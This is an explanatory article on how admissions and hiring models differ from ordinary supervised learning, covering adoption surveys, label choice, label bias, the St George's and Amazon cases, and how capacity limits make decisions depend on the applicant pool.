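# Machine-Learning Predictions in College and Job Admissions: Why Selecting Applicants Differs from Ordinary Supervised Learning

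## What do admissions and hiring models do, and what does ordinary supervised learning assume?

Colleges and employers often receive far more applications than they have places, and many use statistical models to help choose. A screening model scores, ranks or filters applicants, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The simplest is a fixed formula that combines grades and test scores. Developers fit more complex models to past applicants' records, and some newer products use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read essays and résumés.

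Developers usually build such a model from records by supervised learning. They collect past cases whose answers they know, have a computer find a rule that reproduces those answers, and apply the rule to new cases. The method works very well for reading handwritten digits but is much less suited to selecting people, because a college never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done, and its decisions this year shape the data it will have next year.

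### The selection funnel

Admissions and hiring go through similar stages, and people in both fields call the sequence a funnel because fewer applicants remain at each stage. After people apply, a first screen sorts the applications and may reject some. Human readers or interviewers review the rest. The college or employer then makes offers, and some applicants accept. The college or employer sees how those people perform only after they start, over months or years, through grades and graduation at a college or ratings or length of stay in a job.

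In the human stage, a first reader recommends that the college admit, defer or deny each applicant, and a second person, usually more senior, then reviews the application again, as an admissions officer explained on WBUR (2024).

Software is now used at nearly every stage, though much of it does not score applicants. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) describes several cases. Georgia Tech has a tool that reads transfer students' transcripts so that staff don't have to type each course into a database. Stony Brook University is testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters, which might alert an officer to an illness or a death in the family. Caltech asks applicants who submit research projects to discuss them on video with a chatbot, and faculty review the recordings. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill uses software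 to give its human evaluators "data points" about essays and transcripts, which drew many complaints after the student newspaper reported it.

Virginia Tech went further and gave a model a share of the scoring. Each applicant writes four short essays. Until autumn 2025, two people scored every essay. Now one person and one model do, and a second person steps in if their scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrollment management, says the model only confirms the human readers' scores. That is partly right, but no second person reads the essay when the gap is two points or less. The model reduces a large reading load. The university received 57,622 applications in a year for 7,000 first-year seats, and one person reading all those essays at two minutes each would need about 7,700 hours.

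Employers also use models in interviews. According to HR Dive, half of the companies that used AI for interviews in 2025 let it conduct them directly. These uses of AI in hiring vary too much to be analyzed as one thing. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, point out that a platform may search for candidates, estimate whether a person meets the stated requirements, predict whether that person will reply, or recommend an interview. These are separate decisions, and mistakes in each have different consequences. A vendor that combines them into one "match score" can easily claim too much for it.

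### Ranking, rejecting and advising

A model can rank applications for human readers, reject applicants without human review, or give applicants an estimate of their chances, often before they apply.

Employers now commonly use models to rank and sort applicants. The newest figure, from July 2026, is in CPA Practice Advisor's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026), which reports that 87% of hiring managers use AI in at least one stage of recruitment, most commonly to screen résumés. That figure includes managers who only use a chatbot to draft job descriptions. HR Tech Feed's *Survey* gives a narrower estimate from an August 2025 poll of 1,399 workers who knew their company's hiring practices. In that poll, 57% said their company used AI in hiring, and 79% of those companies used it to review résumés, which is about 45% of all the companies. SHRM (2026), the professional body for human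 resources staff, put AI adoption in recruiting at only 27%, though this was higher than in any other human resources function.

Widely used scores can still be unreliable. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms that score CVs and reports in *Humanless Resources?* that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. The platforms also made algorithmic assessment the default, so a recruiter who changed no settings would get the scores.

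Colleges have been slower to adopt AI. The best count comes from a July 2025 survey by the College Board, the organisation behind the SAT admissions test. It went to about 2,800 institutions, and 345 responded. Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report in *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* that 5% used AI to sort and process applicants and their materials, 3% to analyse written materials and 1% to score them automatically. About 270 colleges answered those questions, so 1% is about three colleges. Chatbots were used by 33%. Many more colleges were considering using AI to analyse written materials (19%) or score them (16%) than were already doing so.

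Those answers describe the 2024–25 admissions cycle, before Virginia Tech began using its essay model, and reporting since then suggests wider use. Bloomberg's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) described admissions departments across the country turning to AI to read essays and review transcripts. In September, Sanchez (2026), in *Student Protections Haven’t Kept Up With Higher Ed’s Adoption of AI*, covered a report in which the advocacy group Student Defense found AI in almost every part of college operations, including admissions. In November, Carapezza (2026), in *With little oversight, colleges are using AI to handle admissions work*, reported on colleges that use AI to sort and evaluate applicants, some of which defend it as a way to streamline tasks. These stories show that colleges use AI in admissions but not how many do, so the 5% is a minimum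 that may be out of date.

Counts of "AI" use also leave out older admissions formulas. A formula that weighs grades and class rank is a screening model even if nobody trained it on data. Bloem and colleagues found that 38% of colleges evaluate at least some applicants by an institutional formula, and 35% guarantee admission to at least some applicants who meet criteria set by a state or university system.

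How often software rejects people without human review is much harder to say. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a 2026 poll by Resume Genius, which sells résumé-building tools. In that poll, 6% of hiring managers said AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and 19% said it screens out some candidates using rules that people set. Yet WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of hiring managers say AI automatically rejects applicants before a human reviews them. Wording probably explains part of the gap. If a filter drops every applicant without a nursing licence, one manager might call that automatic rejection and another might call it a rule set by people. But the two Resume Genius figures add up to 25% at most, which is still 40 points lower than 65%, so neither poll deserves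 much weight on this question.

Ranking applicants can effectively reject some of them, even when the software has no reject function. If 500 people apply and a recruiter reads only the top 50 files, the other 450 applicants are rejected without anyone reading their files.

Colleges told Gecker that they do not rely on AI to make admissions decisions, and people who work in admissions seem to think they shouldn't. In February 2025, Gooch and Haviland (2026), in *The Algorithm at the Gate*, asked graduate admissions staff to rate uses of AI from 1 (clearly unethical) to 4 (clearly ethical). Respondents gave an average of 2.89 to a first-pass evaluation followed up by a person, and 1.54 to a decision on the application's quality with no further human evaluation. These are the opinions of about 140 self-selected respondents and do not show what graduate programmes do.

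There is less data on tools that tell applicants their chances of admission than on any other kind, and nobody seems to have counted them. The education company EAB surveyed students about AI and the college search and reports that they are using AI for help, but that would include a student who asks a chatbot for a list of colleges near the coast.

It matters who ran these surveys, because the companies sell products to job seekers or employers. Resume Genius, MyPerfectResume and Resume.org sell résumé services, and applicants who believe that a machine reads résumés first are better customers for all three. Resume Genius's career expert advised job seekers to make their keywords easy to spot. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* is the source of the 65% figure, which comes from a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers, and Resume.org ran the August 2025 poll. Hirevue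 (2026), which sells interviewing and assessment software to employers, surveyed more than 3,100 hiring managers worldwide and reported that 77% of human resources teams use AI weekly or daily, while 41% trust it. There appears to be no government count to compare with these figures. SHRM's *New Research Briefing* (2026), announced in July, acknowledged that there is very little data on how recruiting teams actually use AI.

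The college figures come from organizations with less to gain from a high number, though only about one in eight of the institutions the College Board contacted replied. A smaller survey by AACRAO (2026), the association of registrars and admissions officers, had broadly similar results. It asked about academic operations as a whole, and the most common uses among the 167 institutions that responded in September 2025 were writing content (25 institutions) and chatbots (22).

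### Supervised learning, from scratch

A model can learn to read handwritten digits, such as those in postcodes on envelopes. A scanner turns each digit into a grid of, say, 28 by 28 dots and records the darkness of each dot as a number. Those 784 numbers are the features, written X. A person records which digit each image shows, from 0 to 9. The target, written Y, is the quantity the model should predict, and its recorded value for one case is the label. For a job applicant, X might hold test scores, years of experience and the words of a résumé, and Y might be a manager's rating after a year.

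The model is a function f that takes X and returns a prediction f(X). It contains adjustable numbers, often millions of them, and training means setting those numbers so that the predictions come close to the labels on past cases. To make "close" exact, the developer picks a loss L, which is zero for a correct prediction and larger for a worse one. Given n past cases (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the computer looks for the f that makes the average loss as small as it can:

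(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

A low average error on the training cases is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise the training cases. The developer therefore sets some cases aside before training and tests the finished model on them. If the model classifies 98% of 10,000 held-out digits correctly, then 98% is an estimate of its accuracy on new envelopes. The standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, is only √(0.98 × 0.02 / 10,000), or about 0.14 percentage points.

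That short calculation leans on four working assumptions, all of which digit reading comes near to meeting.

*Every training case has a label.* Anyone who can read can label any image, including those that are hard to read, so whether an image has a label doesn't depend on what someone decided to do with the envelope.

*The label is what we want to predict.* The post office wants to know which digit the writer meant. A labeller sometimes mistakes a carelessly written 4 for a 9, but such errors are rare, and a second labeller catches many of them.

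*Cases are independent of one another.* A 7 on one envelope has no bearing on the digits on the next. This assumption doesn't hold perfectly, because one person's digits resemble each other, so careful developers put all of a writer's digits in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the 10,000 test cases would contain less new information than the 10,000 independent cases the formula is based on, and the 98% would overstate the model's accuracy.

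Ordinary supervised learning assumes that making a prediction does not change the world. If a mail-sorting machine reads a handwritten 7 as a 1, the letter goes to the wrong town, but the digit is still a 7. People go on writing their 7s as before, so next year's envelopes look like this year's.

### What the decision adds

Selection adds a variable that digit reading doesn't have, the decision D. D = 1 if the college or employer accepted the applicant, and D = 0 if it did not. Every past applicant has features X and a decision D, but if Y is later performance, only applicants with D = 1 who took up the offer have a label. Virginia Tech has 7,000 seats and 57,622 applications, so about seven in eight applicants will never have a first-year grade there.

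The held-out test has the same gap because it averages the loss only over people with D = 1, while the model is used to score everyone who applies. The average loss over all applicants can differ from the test result by any amount. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, cited this gap as a reason for colleges to avoid tools that claim to predict social outcomes. In NYU Tandon's *Should colleges use AI in admissions?*, she said, "We don't know how somebody would have done who you didn't admit."

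How badly an assumption fails depends on what the model is trained to predict. Virginia Tech's developers trained their essay model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. If the labels were the readers' scores, as they probably were, then rejected applicants have labels too, because readers also scored their essays. A tool that tells applicants their chances predicts the admission decision D, which is known for every past applicant. Both designs avoid the problem of missing outcomes by predicting human judgments, so they are useful only to the extent that the user wants to know those judgments.

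| Supervised learning assumes | In selection |
|---|---|
| Every training case has a label | Later performance is on record only for people who got an offer and took it up |
| The label is the thing wanted | Grades, ratings and past decisions stand in for the quality that the selector cares about |
| Cases are independent of one another | Places are limited, so one applicant's acceptance can cost another a place |
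| Predicting does not change the world | Decisions determine whose outcomes enter the next training set, and applicants rewrite their applications to suit the filter |

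## What should the model be trained to predict?

Before training can start, a developer has to pick the quantity the model will predict. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that screening models are extremely sensitive to this choice. An employer looking for salespeople could train on revenue, on managers' ratings or on its own past hiring decisions, and each could produce a different shortlist. Kleinberg and colleagues add that outsiders can at least inspect the choice. A recruiter may not know why she preferred one candidate, but a developer has to state the target explicitly, so anyone who gets the records can ask whether it was sensible.

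### Three targets

The past decision is the easiest target to obtain. A model trained on it estimates P(D = 1 | X), the probability that the college would have accepted someone with features X. At best, such a model imitates the decisions the committee would have made.

A later outcome is closer to what most selectors want. Y(1) denotes how an applicant does if accepted, measured by grades, graduation or a performance rating. The model then estimates E[Y(1) | X], the average result that applicants with features X would have if accepted.

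The gain from being accepted is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is how an applicant does if the college accepts them and Y(0) is how the same person does if the college rejects them and they go elsewhere. A model trained to predict this gain estimates E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X].

These targets can rank the same people in different orders. Suppose a college has one place left and three applicants, and the outcome is whether a student graduates within six years. The figures are invented.

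| Applicant | Chance that the past committee would admit | Chance of graduating if admitted | Chance of graduating if rejected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Ben | 50% | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Cara | 20% | 75% | 45% | 30 points |

A model trained to imitate the committee's decisions would select Ana, who went to a school the committee likes and would graduate almost anywhere. A model trained to predict graduation would select Ben. A model trained to predict how much admission raises an applicant's chance of graduating would select Cara, who would otherwise attend a college where most students like her drop out. Suppose 100 applicants like Ben and 100 like Cara compete for 100 places. If the college admits the Caras instead of the Bens, 75 of its own students graduate rather than 95. But the total number of graduates among the 200 applicants rises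 from 140 to 160, because 85 of the Bens would graduate elsewhere, compared with 45 of the Caras.

The right target depends on the selector's purpose. A private employer rarely has a reason to care about Y(0), but a state university meant to raise the number of graduates probably should. For a tool that tells applicants their chances of admission, the past decision is the right target.

The data get scarcer in the same order. A college has a record of its decision on every past applicant, but it observes Y(1) only for those who enrolled. To learn Y(0), it would have to track the applicants it rejected wherever they went, and even then nobody could observe both outcomes for the same person.

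A later outcome is usually still a proxy target. First-year grades depend on which courses a student picks, and a manager's rating depends on the manager. If the target is length of stay, an employee who stayed because they couldn't find another job counts as a success. Some vendors, including the assessment company pymetrics, have used membership in the current workforce as the target, so their models predict how closely applicants resemble present employees.

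Unlike past decisions, outcomes can expose errors in the inputs. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of high school teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. If those students go on to earn better college grades than their letters would suggest, a model that predicts grades and has access to race can correct for the letters. The researchers say it is unclear whether the law would allow this. A model that predicts past decisions has no later evidence to correct with, so if the committee took the letters at face value, the model will reproduce that error.

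### Copying past decisions

Admissions software imitated human decisions before it used machine learning. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that in the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, studied how he and his colleagues screened written applications. He then wrote a program that used hand-written rules to reproduce their grading. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside its human assessors, and the two agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening, which eliminated about three-quarters of applicants.

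The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Higher scores were worse, and the program could add 15 points for a non-European name and added an average of three for women. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) describes how he discovered this in November 1986, when he was a senior lecturer at the school. He happened to walk past an office where an administrator was entering applications, and he asked to see one file scored as a white man's and then as a non-white woman's. The score rose from 19 to 37, which changed the outcome from an interview to a rejection. The 18-point increase equals the sum of the two penalties.

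Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality. The commission found the school guilty of discrimination, which ended the program. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (as copied in the AI Incident Database), reported that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or race. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

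The editorial also partly defends the program, saying it was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". The agreement figure doesn't prove this. Disagreement on 5 to 10% of 2,000 applications would mean 100 to 200 applications a year, more than enough to account for all 60 lost interviews. The program may well have added no bias, since Franglen built it from the panel's habits, but a high rate of agreement can hide a lot of unfairness to a small group. St George's also wasn't an unusually bad school to copy. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school.

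The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin chose the same target for GRADE, a system that estimated how likely the admissions committee was to admit each PhD applicant. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012 using logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. In 2013 it sorted 588 new applicants into 27 likely admits, 148 possible admits and 413 likely rejects. Reviewers had to read only the middle group in full. For everyone else, a reviewer checked the model's score and looked for things missing from its data, such as publications and awards, which took about a fifth as long as a full review. Full reviews fell from 2.06 per applicant in 2011 to 0.62, and Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that the whole process took 145 hours of faculty time instead of 549.

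GRADE's predictions matched the committee's decisions for 87.1% of applicants, but a rule that rejected everyone would have scored 84.4%, because the committee admitted only 92 people. The model was much better at finding clear rejections, and could pick out about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes. But committee members in 2013 saw GRADE's scores, and on most files their task was to say whether they disagreed, so some of the agreement is probably due to the model's influence. Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that showing a reviewer the algorithm's rejection "will inevitably bias the way you look at it". Reviewers in a 2012 trial did not see the scores, but the published accuracy is for 2013.

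Waters and Miikkulainen also gave the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin. All three got zero weight, but this doesn't prove their conclusion that the department decided on academic merit. Their fitting method sets a feature's weight to zero when the feature adds little predictive value beyond the others, and it did so for 369 of the 427 features. If the committee undervalued graduates of women's colleges, the penalty would appear in the weight on the applicant's college, which was one of the largest in the model. Critics made this argument when GRADE became widely known in 2020. Manish Raghavan, then a doctoral student at Cornell working on algorithmic bias, was surprised that nobody appeared to have compared the scores across demographic groups.

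Texas Standard reported that the department stopped using GRADE in "early 2020". The criticism came later that year, after the two developers gave a talk at Maryland, so it did not cause the decision. The university said that changes in its data and software had made the system too hard to maintain.

Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023), in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, used imitation more modestly, to decide the order in which people read applications. A selective US university had used SAT and ACT scores to sort its applicants into top, middle and bottom pools. Staff read every file, starting with the top pool. The researchers trained a model on 80% of 13,248 applications from the 2019–20 cycle to predict admission. They used gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier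 ones. They left out SAT and ACT scores, to mimic a year when applicants did not have to submit them, and they had no transcripts or recommendation letters. They tested the model on the other 2,650 applicants, of whom the university had admitted 309. The SAT-based top pool held 1,509 of these applicants, so they made the model's top pool the same size.

| | Share of the admitted class found | Under-represented minority applicants | Women |
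|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants in the test | 100% | 14.6% | 29.2% |
| SAT-based top pool | 82.5% | 8.7% | 28.6% |
| Model's top pool | 91.9% | 22.9% | 40.0% |
| Model's top pool, without demographic features | 87.1% | 14.6% | 31.5% |
| Admitted class | 100% | 26.9% | 45.3% |

The model found about 29 more of the 309 admitted students than the SAT rule did, and its pool looked much more like the class the university chose. But the model used race and gender. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) point out in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that colleges probably can't legally use such features in a working admissions model, citing the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard. Without them, the model's lead over the SAT rule shrinks to about 14 students, which is small enough to be chance, and the share of minority applicants in the top pool falls by more than a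 third.

The study can't show whether the model found the best applicants, because its only standard is the university's own decisions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that careless use could entrench existing inequities. Agreement with past decisions seems a reasonable goal if the model only sets the order in which people read all the applications, but it is a much weaker basis for deciding which ones get read at all.

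Past decisions also depend on how many places there were. Lee and colleagues give the example of a college orchestra, where admitting one cellist lowers the other cellists' chances. GRADE similarly gave lower scores to people who wanted to study artificial intelligence, because the department had many good applicants in that field and limited room for them. A model trained on such decisions cannot separate applicants who were not good enough from good applicants who were rejected for lack of places.

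### A hire is the product of several stages

Employers' records mix things up further, because a successful hire is the end of a chain of events. Take an employer with 1,000 applicants. It interviews 100 of them and makes 20 offers. Fifteen people accept, and 12 of those are doing well a year later. As probabilities, with each stage conditional on the one before:

P(success) = P(interview) × P(offer | interview) × P(accepts | offer) × P(does well | hired)

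= 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.012

Suppose a developer now labels the 12 successes 1 and everyone else 0. Of the 988 people labeled 0, only three did the job badly. Five turned down an offer, 80 were interviewed but got no offer, and 900 were never interviewed. Those 900 have no results for the later stages, which doesn't mean they would have failed. A model trained on these labels will mostly learn to predict who gets an interview, since that is what separates most of the zeros from the ones.

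The usual solution is to fit a separate model for each stage, using only people who reached it, and to multiply the results if the employer needs a single number. The 80 people who got no offer then count as failures in the offer model and are left out of the job-performance model. Keeping the stages separate also helps the employer decide how to treat each applicant. Someone with a 90% chance of doing well and a 30% chance of accepting has the same product, 27%, as someone with those chances reversed, but the employer would surely want to treat them differently, for instance by working harder to recruit the first. Separate models still have the problem that the people who reach a late stage are a selected group.

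College data have the same problem. Lee and colleagues counted applicants who withdrew as "denied", along with those on the waiting list, although withdrawing is the applicant's decision and may have nothing to do with what the committee thought. They did count everyone who got an offer as admitted, whether or not they enrolled, which kept applicants' enrollment decisions from affecting the label.

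### When the labels are biased

A proxy target does the most harm when it differs systematically from the quantity it stands in for, a problem researchers call label bias. Isley and colleagues cite a medical model that predicted patients' future health spending as a proxy for their future needs. White patients spend more on average than equally sick Black patients, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs.

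Label bias is hard to study in admissions because nobody has unbiased labels for comparison. Isley and colleagues therefore added bias themselves. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy from the 2025–26 cycle, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. They then made corrupted copies of the scores, raising each man's and lowering each woman's by random amounts averaging b points. They varied b from 0 to 2.5 and trained models on the corrupted scores.

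To feed essays, résumés, letters and transcripts to a model, they first used an existing language model to turn the text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a document's content. Each applicant had about 1,000 of these numbers. No field gave the applicant's gender, but a simple model could guess it from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman, so 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect.

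This is how the bias gets in. Let R be the embedding and π(R) the probability that an applicant with that embedding is a man. Men gain b points on average and women lose b, so the best possible prediction of the corrupted score is

(best prediction of the true score) + b × π(R) − b × (1 − π(R))

which simplifies to

(best prediction of the true score) − b + 2b × π(R)

If we change only the names, pronouns and other signs of gender in an application from a woman's to a man's, the prediction changes by 2b times the change in π(R), plus any change in the first term. Isley and colleagues measured the change in π(R) at 0.912 and the change in the first term at −0.67. With b at 2.5, the same application therefore scores about 3.9 points higher as a man's, on a scale where most applicants get between 10 and 17. If R contained no information about gender, π(R) would not change and the added bias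 would cancel out of the comparison.

When the top 20% by predicted score were admitted, the share of women fell steadily as b rose and was practically zero at 2.5. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women. A b of 2.5 puts five points between a man and a woman of equal merit, which is extreme, so the declines at smaller values are more relevant to real committees.

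Deleting the signs of gender before computing the embeddings did not fully hide gender. When Isley and colleagues tried this, a model could still guess gender with an AUC of 81.2%, presumably from differences in what men and women had done and how they and their referees wrote about it. Another approach, removing everything statistically related to gender from the embedding, forces the admitted class to have the same gender mix as the applicants, which is unfair to whichever group applied with stronger files. Isley and colleagues also tried averaging each applicant's predicted scores as a man and as a woman. This always gives the male and female versions of an applicant the same score, but it admitted noticeably fewer women than the best method did.

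Their own remedy gives the model only information that admissions officers consider relevant. They wrote a rubric of 396 items with the programme's staff. Fourteen items concern the essays, 8 work history, 39 the recommendation letters, and 335 the academic record, including grades in particular courses. OpenAI's GPT-5 models filled in the items for every applicant, and another model then learned from the corrupted scores how much weight to give each item.

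Switching the signs of gender barely changed this model's predictions at any level of b. Of all the methods compared, it also selected the most gender-balanced classes and the ones with the highest true scores. The embedding model predicted the corrupted scores better than the rubric model did, but was worse at predicting the true ones. Real developers have only the corrupted scores, so a developer who picked the model with the best accuracy on held-out data would have kept the embedding model over the rubric model.

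Isley and colleagues name three drawbacks of isolating the relevant facts. Writing a good rubric takes a lot of expert time. A rubric that omits group membership can't support policies that depend on it, such as affirmative action. And biased labels can still distort the weights. For example, if women do more public service and the labels undervalue women, the model may learn to undervalue public service.

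Two features of the experiment also made it easier for the method to succeed. The artificial bias depended only on gender, whereas a real committee's bias might depend on a career break or membership of a women's sports team. The officers' own scores also served as the "truth", and they had based those scores on roughly the same criteria as the rubric. The experiment therefore does not show whether the students the rubric model ranks highest would do better in the programme.

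### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known failure in this field, Amazon's recruiting tool, may have had a different cause from the one people usually give. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reported that an Amazon team began building models in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained 500 models on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, to recognise some 50,000 terms. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon edited out those effects but couldn't be sure that others would not appear, and it disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

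The usual explanation is that Amazon had favoured men and the models reproduced that bias. Isley and colleagues suggest that missing features could have had the same effect even if the labels were fair. Suppose a skill matters for the job and is more common among the men who apply, but the model's inputs don't capture it. The model will then rely on inputs that correlate with the skill, including words that reveal gender, and will score a woman who has the skill too low because fewer of the women who apply have it.

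They have some evidence that this happens. In their own data, with no bias added, the embedding model scored the same application 0.67 points lower when the applicant was a man than when the applicant was a woman. When they also gave the model the rubric items, the gap almost disappeared. The gap therefore probably arose because the embeddings left out something relevant that was more common among women, not because the officers' scores were biased against men.

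It is unclear whether bad labels or missing features caused the problems at Amazon, because Dastin did not report what label the models were predicting. Two details in his account fit the missing-features explanation. The models gave little weight to common programming skills and more to verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which men's résumés used more often. They also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results. Models with good information about skill should have done better, even if their labels were biased. But bad labels could also produce random-looking results, and both faults may have been present. The distinction matters because correcting one fault would not correct the other.

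### Scoring without any local labels

In the rubric method, a language model answers narrow questions about each file, and a second model trained on local scores weights the answers. Many employers could now skip that second step. They can give a general language model a job description and a résumé and ask for a score out of ten, without needing any records of their own.

This removes the most direct way for an organisation's past bias to reach its model. If St George's had worked this way, no one would have fitted a model to the panel's habits. But the score can still reflect other people's judgments, because the language model's developer trained it on a very large amount of text and then adjusted it using ratings of its answers. Whatever that text and those ratings associate with a good candidate can affect the score, and the employer can't examine either of them. Most of the advantage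 that Kleinberg and colleagues saw in having a stated target is also lost, because only the wording of the request is left to inspect.

An 8 out of 10 from a general language model also doesn't correspond to a known rate of any outcome until someone compares such scores with results, using the kind of testing a later section describes. By contrast, when Lee and colleagues divided applicants into ten groups by predicted chance of admission, the actual admission rate in each group was close to the predicted rate.

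The rubric scores, which GPT-5 models produced, barely changed when Isley and colleagues switched the signs of gender. This is good evidence that gender has little effect on how the models answer narrow factual questions, but weaker evidence about their overall judgments. Most of the items concerned academic record, and the researchers left the transcripts unchanged because they contained no names or gendered words. Only the items drawn from essays, résumés and letters had much chance of changing.

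An organisation without usable labels can still choose its target openly. It can write down its criteria, have a language model score applicants on each one separately, and set the weights itself. Many colleges already use similar formulas, but here a language model reads the applications. Staff can then debate the weights, such as whether a year of work experience should count as much as a grade in calculus.

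## Why does one applicant's result depend on who else applies?

Places are limited, so whether an applicant is admitted depends on who else applies. A model that imitates past decisions treats the label "admitted" as if it depended on the applicant alone. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) analyze the problems this causes in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, using proofs and a test on New York City's high school admissions.

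### The same file in two different years

Suppose a school has 100 places and takes the applicants with the highest average grades. One year the hundredth-best applicant has an average of 88. The next year a neighbouring school closes, more strong students apply, and the hundredth-best has 91. An applicant with an average of 89 would be admitted in the first year and rejected in the second, although neither the application nor the school's rule has changed.

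New data can differ from training data in two ways. In covariate shift, the distribution of features, P(X), changes, but the right answer for each case stays the same. For example, a digit reader may see more 7s one year than the next. In concept drift, the right answer for the same case changes, which in admissions means that P(D = 1 | X), the chance of acceptance given features X, changes. For a grade of 89, that probability fell from 1 to 0.

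When places are limited, a change in who applies can cause concept drift, so the two often occur together. A developer who checks only whether new applicants resemble old ones will underestimate the problem, because the model can be wrong even about applicants identical to those in its training data.

A change in one school's admission rule can also affect who gets into another school, by changing who applies there. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of research on school choice, gives an example from the economist Fuhito Kojima. School A has two places and school B has one. Students 1 and 2 belong to a majority group and prefer A, while student 3 belongs to a minority group and prefers B. All three get their first choice. School A then decides to take at most one majority student, to help the minority. It turns away student 2, who applies to B. School B ranks student 2 above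 student 3, so it now rejects student 3, even though neither its rule nor student 3's file has changed. Student 3 ends up at A.

### Counting what one newcomer can change

Economists describe such decisions with a choice function, a rule that takes a whole applicant pool S and returns the set of people accepted, C(S). A school with q places that fills as many as it can will accept q people, or everyone if fewer than q apply.

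Dong and colleagues measure two properties of a choice function. Instability is about how many existing decisions one new applicant can change. Add a newcomer to the pool and compute

(existing applicants who go from rejected to accepted) + (existing applicants who go from accepted to rejected)

The instability of a selection rule, written d, is the largest number of decisions about existing applicants that any one newcomer can change in any pool, so k newcomers can change at most d × k of these decisions.

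A rule that accepts everyone with a grade above 85 has an instability of 0, but a school with limited places cannot follow such a rule for every possible pool. If a school has q places and only q people apply, it would accept all of them. If two separate groups of q people apply together, it must reject q people whom it would have accepted if only their own group had applied.

When places are limited, the lowest possible instability is 1, meaning that a newcomer can displace one person and change nothing else. Dong and colleagues prove that a rule achieves this exactly when no accepted applicant would lose a place because somebody else withdrew, a property economists call substitutability. More decisions change only if the newcomer's arrival also gets a previously rejected applicant in, because the school then needs a second place. That applicant would lose the place if the newcomer withdrew,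 which substitutability rules out.

For a rule with an instability of 1, variability is the number of different accepted applicants who could lose their place, depending on who the newcomer is. A school that ranks everyone by grade has a variability of 1, because a newcomer can displace only the lowest-ranked accepted applicant.

Now suppose a school has two places. It accepts the applicant with the best English score, then the remaining applicant with the best maths score. Ana has 90 in English and 60 in maths, and Ben has 70 and 85. Both get in. The table shows what happens if Dan or Eve also applies.

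| Newcomer | English | Maths | Who gets the English place | Who gets the maths place | Who loses a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Ana | Ben | – |
| Dan | 95 | 50 | Dan | Ben | Ana |
| Eve | 50 | 95 | Ana | Eve | Ben |

Each newcomer displaces one person, so the instability here is 1. That person could be either Ana or Ben, so the variability is 2. Ben gets in and Ana doesn't when Dan applies, but Ana gets in and Ben doesn't when Eve applies. No single score can reproduce both results, because Ben would need a higher score than Ana in the first case and a lower one in the second.

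### What a score can represent

A model that compares each applicant's score with a fixed cut-off makes the same prediction for an applicant whether 200 people apply or 2,000. Its instability is therefore 0, and it cannot represent any rule with limited places. In the example with 100 places, a model that learned a cut-off of 88 would predict too many acceptances the following year.

Ranking all the applicants by score and taking the top q works better, because the cut-off then rises when the pool gets stronger. But with a single ranking, the lowest-ranked accepted applicant is always the next to be displaced. Dong and colleagues prove that this method can reproduce a selection rule only if that rule also selects applicants by a single order of merit.

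This limit comes from scoring people one at a time, so a more flexible model or more data won't remove it. The neural networks in *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) avoid it by taking a whole set of options and returning the chosen subset, so the appeal of one option can depend on the others. A college would have little data to train such a network. Each year's pool is a single example of a set and a choice, so ten years of records contain only ten examples, however many thousands of people applied.

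Many schools combine several rankings. If a school fills its places from n rankings, one after another, the variability is between 1 and n. A similar limit applies when an employer fills several different jobs from one pool by finding the assignment with the best total fit. One newcomer can displace at most one person, but the number of people who might be displaced can be as high as the number of different rankings used for the jobs.

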